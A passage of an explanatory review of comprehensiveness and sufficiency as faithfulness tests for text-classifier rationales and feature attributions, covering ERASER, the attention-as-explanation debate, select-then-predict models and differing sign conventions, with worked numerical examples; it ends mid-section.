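# Comprehensiveness and sufficiency as tests of whether rationales and feature attributions are faithful, from ERASER to the soft variants

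## What rationales and feature attributions are, and what makes them faithful

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two tests of explanations for the output of machine-learning models that process text. These explanations identify some words of the input as the ones that mattered to the model. To measure comprehensiveness, a researcher deletes those words and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. To measure sufficiency, the researcher keeps only those words and deletes the rest. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set the standard form of both tests in *ERASER*, a benchmark (a shared collection of datasets and scoring rules) for models that give reasons for their predictions.

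A film review of nine words is enough to show the pieces: "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". A sentiment classifier takes in the sentence and outputs a probability for each class, positive or negative. Suppose it puts 0.94 on positive (this figure and the others in the example are invented). A rationale is a subset of the input's words offered as the reason for the output, here perhaps "amazingly well". A feature attribution gives a score to every token, that is, to every word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit:

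| A | cop | story | that | understands | the | medium | amazingly | well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

An attribution becomes a rationale if we keep only its few highest-scoring tokens, so the same test can be used for both. If removing "amazingly well" lowers the probability to 0.58, those words affected the prediction. They are nearly enough to produce it if the probability stays at 0.91 when the input contains only those words.

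Attribution scores can be computed in several ways. One is to use the attention weights that the model already computes. An attention layer gives each token's internal representation a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes on the weighted sum, so tokens with large weights seem important. Gradient methods, also called saliency maps, compute how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token shifted by a tiny amount. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the real one. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as scores. The most direct method, leaving one word out, deletes a token, runs the model again and records the drop in probability. Random scores, which don't depend on the model, serve as a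 baseline that a real method should beat.

These methods often disagree. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ran the nine-word review through a small neural classifier, and LIME, leave-one-out, saliency and integrated gradients each spread the importance differently over the words. One test of faithfulness ranked LIME's explanation best of the four, while sufficiency, another test, ranked it last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method rests on some assumption about what it means for a feature to be absent, or about what to compare the input with.

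### Plausible and faithful

Suppose that nearly all the reviews of police films in the classifier's training data were favourable, and that the classifier came to rely on "cop" as a sign of praise. An explanation that highlights "cop" is then faithful, because it reflects what the model relied on, even though nobody asked to mark the evidence for a positive verdict would choose that word. People would choose "amazingly well", so an explanation that highlights those words is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is wrong about this classifier.

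Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, distinguish whether an explanation is faithful from whether users find it convincing. They imagine an explanation that is faithful to system A and convincing to its users, then replace A with a system B that reaches its output in a different way, while keeping the explanation the same. Users will find the explanation as convincing as before, because nothing they can see has changed, but it no longer describes the system they are using.

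The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation. United States law already requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that these must be the reasons the decision was based on, even when a black-box model made it.

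Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Most later work starts from some version of this definition. It follows, as they point out, that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply a set of correct answers. They mark what a sensible reader would rely on, but the model may rely on something else, most obviously when its prediction is wrong. So there is normally no ground truth to check an explanation against, unless a researcher has deliberately planted a cue for the model to use.

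An explanation can help its users without being faithful, so measuring how much it helps does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked.

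Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. At the time, researchers mostly treated it as a yes-or-no matter and looked for counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg think counterexamples will always exist, because an explanation simplifies what the model computed and so loses information that matters for some inputs. A strict standard therefore rejects every method and cannot distinguish useful methods from useless ones. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough to use for film reviews but not for question answering.

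The argument against the strict standard is strong, but it doesn't specify the scale for measuring faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this and leave the formal definition as a challenge for the field. Six years later, Shanklin and colleagues doubt that a single scale exists. They treat faithfulness as a common but incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. Metrics complete the specification differently, depending on which altered inputs are compared and which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and someone has to defend those choices for the use at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves, in later work that Shanklin and colleagues quote, called the requirement "vague and incomplete". Comprehensiveness and sufficiency provide the numbers that a graded notion needs, but whether a higher number means a more faithful explanation is a separate question.

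### Deleting the evidence

Researchers had no ground truth to check attributions against, so they tested them against the model's behaviour. If the words an attribution marks as important did matter, removing them should change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg place this reasoning under what they call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They report the assumption without endorsing it, and the film review shows how it can fail. If "amazingly" and "well" could each produce the positive verdict alone, deleting either one would change nothing, and leave-one-out would score both near zero.

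Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, were deleting rationales twelve years before ERASER, for a different purpose. They wanted better classifiers from less training data. Annotators highlighted the phrases in a film review that would tell someone to see the film, or to avoid it, and the researchers named these phrases rationales. From each training review they then made several contrast examples, copies with one highlighted phrase removed. A good classifier, they reasoned, should be less sure about the copy than about the original. For a positive review with word vector $x$ and a contrast example $v$, they required the classifier's weights $w$ to satisfy

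$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is a margin, with some slack for cases that would not fit. On the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews stripped of their rationales, and on the rationales alone. Both did worse than classifiers trained on whole reviews, and those trained on the rationales alone did worst. The later tests also either remove the rationale or keep only the rationale. But people chose these rationales, and the experiments measured what a classifier could learn from the text, so they could not show whether a particular trained model had relied on a particular phrase.

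That came from work on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heat maps, the image counterpart of attribution scores. They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the heat map's scores, and replaced them with random pixel values one after another, most relevant first. If the heat map had ranked the squares well, the classifier's score $f$ for its predicted class should drop steeply at the start. They summed up the curve in the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

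$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the brackets denote an average over all images. A larger value means a better ranking.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each picture, in 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, and used a random order of replacement as the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored best on all three. Gradient heat maps did worse than the random order on one collection, whose pictures differed from the classifier's training pictures. Samek and colleagues deliberately left human judgement of the heat maps out of the score, writing that a heat map "always represents the classifier's view" and need not match human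 intuition.

### The dispute over attention

Papers on text processing regularly presented attention weights as showing why a model had reached its answer. The model already computed these weights, so researchers needed no separate method to produce an explanation. The weights also summed to 1 and made attractive visualizations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this interpretation, mostly on BiLSTM models, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions.

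Jain and Wallace give the example of a scathing film review that the model rated 0.01, almost certainly negative. The attention weight was on "waste", which looks like a plausible explanation. They then constructed a different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across their datasets, attention also agreed poorly with other measures of importance. On a large set of film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In a much simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole sentence into every position, so a weight on the position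 of "waste" is not a weight on that word alone.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used erasure to test a weaker requirement, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer rather than of the original words. They set weights to zero one at a time, starting with the largest, rescaled the rest, and counted how many they had to remove before the model changed its decision. Removing weights in this order often changed the decision sooner than removing them in a random order. Ranking by gradients worked better still. In every model that mixed context into its word representations, gradients changed the decision sooner than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe guide.

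Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them, so the inserted weights might be ones the trained model would never produce. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged this, and also that one prediction can have several adequate explanations. The objection considerably weakens the swapped-weights experiment, but it weakens Serrano and Smith's result less, because their experiment started from the model's own weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests gave evidence for both sides. They did find alternative attention weights by training a whole model adversarially, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) takes this as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

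Bastings and Filippova note that the dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have many. The correlations above do not carry over to Transformers. The requirement that explanations be tested against the model's behaviour, however natural they look, outlasted the dispute.

### Rationales by construction

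Jain and Wallace saw a possible solution in models that select a small set of words and predict from those alone, since the selected words are then responsible for the output by design. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) had already introduced such a model. One network, the generator, selects words, and another, the encoder, predicts from only those words. The two train together, with penalties for prediction error, for each selected word and for scattered selections, so the rationale should be short, fairly continuous and enough for the prediction. Training requires no annotated rationales. When predicting appearance ratings from beer reviews, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators had labelled as being about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based model. The last two percentages measure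 agreement with people, and therefore plausibility, while the claim to faithfulness rests on the model's design.

With this design, a selection can be short and sufficient but worthless as an explanation. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a generator that works out the label from the full text, then selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The encoder can then predict perfectly from a single word, because the word's position reveals the label. They call this degeneration, and something similar happened in practice. For a review complaining of cloudy beer that looked "pretty gross", one version of the model without a safeguard selected a full stop, "looks" and "no" twice.

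Their remedy was to control what the generator leaves behind. They required that the leftover text should not suffice for predicting the label, and named this condition comprehensiveness. With $R$ for the rationale, $R^c$ for the remaining words, $Y$ for the label and $H$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the given words are known, the condition is

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

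for some constant $h$. To enforce it they added a third network, which learns to predict the label from the leftovers, and they rewarded the generator when that network did badly. A generator that picks only first and last words now pays for it, since all the real evidence stays in the leftovers. On the cloudy beer, the full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

Yu and colleagues used the condition to train models, and they trained their third network to predict from the text left outside the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues, who included Jain and Wallace, turned the contrast examples from Zaidan and colleagues and the pair of conditions from Yu and colleagues into measurements. These compare a model's probabilities on the full input and on a shortened one, without retraining the model.

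## Comprehensiveness and sufficiency as ERASER defined them

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) so that researchers could compare results on rationales. Until then, each group had used its own datasets and measures of quality. The benchmark puts seven existing datasets into one format, in which each text has a label and the words or passages that people marked as supporting it. It also includes baseline models and scoring code. A preprint appeared in 2019, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020.

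The datasets differ greatly in text length and in how much of each text the annotators marked. The figures below come from the preprint, and the last column describes the training texts.

| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,580 | 6.6% |
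| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a reading question true? | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a common-sense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it, or neither? | 16 | 27.3% |

People who justify a label tend to stop once they have marked enough. For some texts, DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid annotators to mark everything that supports the label. Medical professionals took 31 minutes on average to do this for one clinical-trial article. In film reviews, the marked share of the text rose from about 7% to 19%. The benchmark calls these annotations "comprehensive", which makes them easy to confuse with the comprehensiveness score. The annotations cover all the evidence a reader could use,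 whereas the score measures how one model responds when some words are removed from its input. Human rationales affect the score only through their length, as explained below.

DeYoung and colleagues wrote that the best way to measure faithfulness was "an open question". They offered their two tests as reasonable starting measures and hoped others would design better ones. They thought *ERASER*'s public ranking of models was better viewed as a results board than as a leaderboard, since they did not want to privilege any one metric. Even so, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still describes both tests as widely adopted.

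### The two formulas

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the class that the model predicts for the full input. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the input without the rationale's tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The class $j$ stays fixed even if the model predicts another class on the shortened text. It need not be the correct class, so both tests also work on mistaken predictions.

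In the nine-word review from the previous section, the probability of "positive" was 0.94 on the full text, 0.58 without "amazingly well" and 0.91 with only those two words. The comprehensiveness of "amazingly well" is therefore 0.36 and its sufficiency 0.03. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, because the score measures how far the rationale falls short of being sufficient.

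Both formulas start with the model's predicted probability on the full text and subtract its probability on part of that text. Comprehensiveness uses the text without the rationale, and sufficiency uses the rationale alone. The comprehensiveness of "amazingly well" therefore equals the sufficiency of the other seven words. A rationale does well on both tests if the model makes nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone but not from the remaining words.

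Many rationales score well on only one of the two measures. If either of two sentences is enough for the classifier to reach its prediction, a rationale that contains just one of them has a good sufficiency score, near 0, but a poor comprehensiveness score, also near 0. A rationale that contains only "not" from "not bad at all" has the opposite problem, because deleting "not" may reverse the prediction, but the word alone gives the classifier very little information.

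The two tests can rank two rationales in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four input features in which adding a feature never lowers the score. With the scores rescaled to probabilities, the full input gets 1. Features 2 and 3 alone get 0.35, and removing them leaves 0.25. Features 3 and 4 alone get 0.30, and removing them leaves 0.05. The first pair is better on sufficiency (0.65 against 0.70), and the second is better on comprehensiveness (0.95 against 0.75). Choosing between them requires deciding whether it matters more that the rationale is enough to support the prediction or that the rest of the input is not.

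### Negative values

Each score ranges from −1 to 1. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction after losing the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call "quite counter-intuitive" if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. This can happen when the rationale contains words that count against the predicted class. Attention weights are never negative, and some gradient methods discard the sign of the gradient, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class, such as "dull" in a favourable review, can still get a high importance score.

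Negative sufficiency is less strange. It means that the model is more confident when given only the rationale than when given the whole text, which is to be expected if the rationale collects all the praise from a mixed review and leaves out the complaints. Under the rule that lower is better, a sufficiency of −0.10 beats a sufficiency of 0. That is hard to defend, since the rationale then supports the prediction more strongly than the text on which the model based it. The code of ferret, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, marks sufficiency as a score for which lower is better, with a minimum of −1, but lists 0 as the best value.

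### From scores to a rationale

The formulas require a definite set of words, but a feature attribution gives every token a score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore build a rationale from the $k_d$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k_d$ is the average length of the human rationales in dataset $d$. In the preprint, this threshold was 10% of the text for film reviews and 30% for e-SNLI. For most datasets it was the annotators' average rounded up to the next ten per cent. The exception was Evidence Inference, where the threshold was 20% although annotators marked 1.3% of a typical article, or 4.5% when asked to be exhaustive.

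This method takes only one extra run of the model for each test, whereas leave-one-out takes one for every token. But the length of a human rationale reflects how much text people need to justify a label, and a classifier may rely on much less or much more. DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the threshold "rather ad-hoc" and warned that another choice could give quite different results. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that many datasets have no human rationales to average, and that a threshold that changes with the dataset makes scores from different datasets incomparable.

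The final version of *ERASER* therefore averages over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues call the result AOPC, after the area over the perturbation curve that Samek and colleagues had used for images. With $r_k$ for the rationale at the $k$-th cut-off and $|B| = 5$ for the number of cut-offs, the printed formula for comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right].$$

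The sum starts at $k = 0$, where the rationale is still empty, so it has six terms and the formula divides by six.

### One review at five cut-offs

In this example, a film review has 100 tokens, so the percentages are also token counts. An attribution method ranks "superb" first, puts most of the other praise in the top 20, and places a complaint about the ending in the bottom half. The classifier gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being positive. All the probabilities are invented.

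| Tokens in the rationale | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

With one token, the attribution scores poorly on both tests. Deleting "superb" changes little because plenty of other praise remains, and "superb" alone is weak evidence. With ten tokens, the preprint's threshold for film reviews, the same attribution scores well on both. With 20 and 50 tokens, the rationale contains most of the praise but not the complaint, so sufficiency is slightly negative. The scores in this example change smoothly as the rationale grows, but DeYoung and colleagues note that real curves can go up and down.

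The five comprehensiveness values add up to 1.64. *ERASER*'s formula also counts the empty rationale as a sixth term, which adds 0 because nothing is removed, so the score is 1.64 / 6 = 0.273. Chan and colleagues use *ERASER*'s five cut-offs but average only those five terms, which gives 1.64 / 5 = 0.328, a fifth higher for the same method, model and review.

Sufficiency is less clear, because *ERASER* says only that its average works analogously. The five values add up to 0.54, so Chan and colleagues' formula gives 0.108. The six-term average depends on which input the model receives at $k = 0$. If the input stays intact, the extra term is 0 and the average is 0.090. If the model instead receives only the empty rationale, which contains no text, and gives "positive" a probability of 0.55, the extra term is 0.40 and the average is 0.157.

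Dividing by five or by six does not change which method scores best within a paper. Neither does the choice at $k = 0$, since it adds the same term for every attribution of the same input. These choices do distort comparisons between papers. A comprehensiveness of 0.187 under the printed *ERASER* formula corresponds to 0.224 under Chan and colleagues', and a reader comparing the two might mistake the difference for an improvement.

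For short texts, the score also depends on how the code rounds to whole tokens. In a sentence pair of 16 tokens, the top 1% is about a sixth of a token and the top 5% is less than one. ferret skips any cut-off that selects the same tokens as the previous one and averages over the rest, so an average over "five cut-offs" may contain only three.

### The benchmark's results

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier for each dataset and scored several attributions of that classifier, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. For film reviews and e-SNLI, the classifier combined BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018, with a recurrent layer. For the longest texts, it was a recurrent network on fixed word vectors. The researchers also measured how well each attribution matched the human rationales, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is 1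 if every token the annotators marked scores higher than every token they left unmarked.

On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093 for LIME, 0.129 and 0.097 for attention, and 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. LIME and attention both clearly beat the random baseline, especially on sufficiency. LIME's lead over attention is almost entirely in comprehensiveness, since the 0.004 gap in sufficiency is negligible. Deleting even random words lowers the classifier's confidence somewhat. LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.129 above that random level, and attention's is 0.071 above it. LIME may have had an advantage because it and the tests both alter the text and measure the model's output.

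However, attention agreed best with the annotators, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. The preprint, which compared attention only with simple gradients, had found a similar split. Gradients had higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets and better sufficiency on four, while attention agreed better with the annotators on six. Choosing between these explanations by their resemblance to human rationales would therefore usually have favored the one with lower comprehensiveness.

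On e-SNLI, attention did worse than chance on sufficiency. It scored 0.583, against 0.487 for random scores, so randomly chosen words preserved more of the model's confidence than the words with the most attention. The classifier was accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 in the preprint, so a weak model doesn't explain the result. The inputs may be part of the problem, because at the smallest cut-offs the model receives only a word or two instead of a pair of sentences. That would explain why all the sufficiency scores are high, but not why attention's is higher than random. In the preprint, which used a single threshold of 30%, gradients reached a comprehensiveness of 0.451 on this dataset and attention only 0.115, although the two agreed about equally well with the annotators.

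The scores for Evidence Inference barely separate the methods. In the preprint, comprehensiveness was 0.001 for attention and 0.009 for gradients, even though the test removed a fifth of an article of nearly 5,000 tokens. Sufficiency was slightly negative for both, at −0.022 and −0.079. Yet the two attributions were very different, with an AUPRC of 0.506 for attention and 0.020 for gradients. The classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.428 on three classes, and it probably didn't rely on any particular part of the article. If so, no attribution could have scored well, and the near-zero results reflect the classifier more than the explanations.

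These results are all for small classifiers from 2019 and 2020, so they do not establish how attention or LIME would compare on a current language model. They show that a comprehensiveness of 0.1 is respectable on one dataset and close to random on another, so scores should be compared with a random baseline from the same model and data.

### Models exempt from the tests

*ERASER* did not apply either test to models that first select a rationale and then predict from those words alone, such as the generator and encoder of Lei and colleagues. DeYoung and colleagues regarded these models as "faithful by design", because we know which words the predictor used, and reported only how well their rationales agreed with human ones. The tests do look redundant here, since the model's prediction is already its output on $r$ alone, which makes sufficiency 0 by construction.

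The benchmark's own results give a reason for doubt. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model both with and without guidance from human rationales. On MultiRC, the words the unguided version selected had no overlap with the human rationales (a token-level F1 of 0.000, against 0.456 for the guided version), yet its predictions were almost as good (0.652 against 0.655). The same thing happened on CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues suspected that training had degenerated in these cases. Whatever the cause, the model predicted well without selecting the evidence that people would cite, and because of the exemption, nobody checked what its predictions were based on.

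The selector may make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, like the generator in the previous section that revealed the label through a word's position. To test whether this could happen in real models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a separate classifier to predict the original model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on a large set of film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles in four categories, where chance was 25%. On Evidence Inference it did no better than chance.

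For FRESH, a model whose selector and predictor train separately, the figure fell to 54.2% on film reviews, but on Evidence Inference it was 38.9%, above the chance level of 33.3%. Separate training therefore reduces the leak in some cases but does not eliminate it. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the experiment shows that the positions carry information about the decision, but does not prove that the predictor uses it.

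A selector can also base its decision on one word and pass a different word to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and it has also learned from human rationales to select words like "disappointed". It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". The rationale is exactly the text the predictor received, but it leaves out the word that led to the decision.

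Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, conclude that a rationale explains no more than the selector behind it. If nobody understands why the selector chose those words, accepting its choice is like accepting the output of any other black box. They also tested the selector's stability by replacing single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and keeping the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. This instability undermines the idea that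 one can read the model's reasons off the selected words, though it is not evidence of a hidden code.

The tests could have caught some of this if *ERASER* had applied them to the whole model, including the selector. Suppose a selector signals "positive" by picking the first word of the text. If that word is deleted and the whole model is run again, the selector can still classify the review from the remaining text and pick the new first word. The probability then hardly changes, so comprehensiveness is near 0. The same check exposes the problem in the example of the film about Iran, because "Iran" is still in the text after "disappointed" is deleted. It would miss a subtler case that Zheng and colleagues describe, in which the selector outputs all the relevant evidence along with its coded signal. Deleting that rationale lowers the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness is high despite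 the coded signal.

The exemption is therefore justified only for the narrow claim that the predictor used these words and no others. It does not extend to the claim that the words explain the model's decision, which is what most readers would take "faithful" to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the steps. The model first predicts from the full text, a selector then looks for supporting words, and a final check tests whether the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone, which is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency. Newer models have not removed the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that select-then-predict systems built on pretrained language models still produce worse rationales than those built on older recurrent networks.

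### Sign conventions in later papers

Researchers still use both tests, though not always with *ERASER*'s names or sign convention. Chan and colleagues, Zaman and Belinkov, Shanklin and colleagues and *Towards Transparent AI* keep the original one, in which higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) treats comprehensiveness as a test of "necessity", which is arguably a clearer name.

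*SAE-Audit* (2026) applies the tests to large language models that predict whether a clinical trial will be completed, or estimate its sample size, and quote up to five pieces of evidence from the trial protocol. It measures the absolute change in the prediction when the quoted passages are removed or when only they are kept, and compares this with the change for random passages of the same number and length. As in *ERASER*, higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency scores are better, but scores can't be negative, so the sufficiency test penalises a rationale that makes the model more confident than the full text did as if it had lost information.

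*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only the predicted label, not probabilities. Comprehensiveness is the share of cut-offs at which removing the rationale changes the label, and sufficiency is the share at which keeping only the rationale preserves it. Higher is now better for both, as it is in the normalised versions, which rescale the scores by the model's response to an empty input.

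The 100-token review comes out differently under each convention, here with a plain average over the five cut-offs:

| What the score records | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.328 | 0.108 | Lower |
| Absolute change in probability | 0.328 | 0.120 | Lower |
| Label changed or preserved | 0.40 | 1.00 | Higher |

A sufficiency of 1.00 is perfect in the last row but would be the worst possible score in the first. *Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to another evaluation toolkit, EvalxNLP, marks its soft version of sufficiency as lower is better, the opposite of the normalised convention. If a paper prints no formula, readers can usually tell which direction is better by comparing its scores with the random baseline. On *ERASER*'s film reviews, random scores had a sufficiency of 0.330 and LIME had 0.093, so lower must be better, although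 attention on e-SNLI shows why readers should check more than one method.

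## What a score depends on besides the explanation

A comprehensiveness or sufficiency score depends on the explanation being tested, how the model combines words, and what the model predicts when it is given no words.

### When one word is enough and when it takes two

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "gripping", and two toy classifiers ignore every other word. The either-word model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if at least one of the two words is present. The both-words model gives 0.95 only if both are present. Otherwise, each model gives 0.50.

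| Model | Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word | superb | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Either-word | superb, gripping | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both-words | superb | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both-words | superb, gripping | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the either-word model, "superb" alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is no higher than an ignored word's. In the both-words model, "superb" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, the highest any rationale can reach there, but its sufficiency is no better than an ignored word's. A researcher who used only sufficiency could therefore not tell half the evidence from all of it in the either-word model, and one who used only comprehensiveness could not do so in the both-words model.

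A faithful rationale for the both-words model has to include both words. For the either-word model, what counts as faithful depends on whether the rationale is meant to show that its words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. "Superb" is enough, but the prediction does not depend on it. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with low income or missed payments, and an applicant has both. A notice that lists only low income gives a sufficient reason, but an applicant who earns more next year will be refused again because of the missed payments. The official interpretation of the US rule, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason, so a faithful notice here has to list both.

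The two models then have the same two-word rationale even though they work differently. A set of words can't show whether a model combines them with "or" or with "and". A list of attribution scores can't either, since equal scores for the two words would fit both models.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity formally. A set of features is sufficient if the model's output from those features alone stays within a small tolerance of its output on the full input. It is necessary if the output without them comes within that tolerance of a baseline, the model's average output when it has none of the input's features. In the either-word model, each word alone is sufficient but only the pair is necessary. The reverse is true in the both-words model. The paper proposes searching for a small set that minimises a weighted combination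 of the two differences in output, which would pick out the pair in both models.

Real classifiers show both patterns. Carton, Rathore and Tan give examples in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, where they define sufficiency as one minus the fall in probability, so that 1 is the best score. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other insult was enough for the classifier to keep its prediction. In a passage about an album's release, the annotator left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports a case similar to the either-word one inside large language models. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a change in one attention score shifts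 weight to or from the others. Gradients for an influential score can then vanish, which makes attribution methods underestimate its importance.

### The model's default answer

Carton and colleagues scored human rationales on six datasets. Four came from ERASER: the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The other two were WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (short excerpts from film reviews). On each dataset they trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), an LSTM (a recurrent network) and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT.

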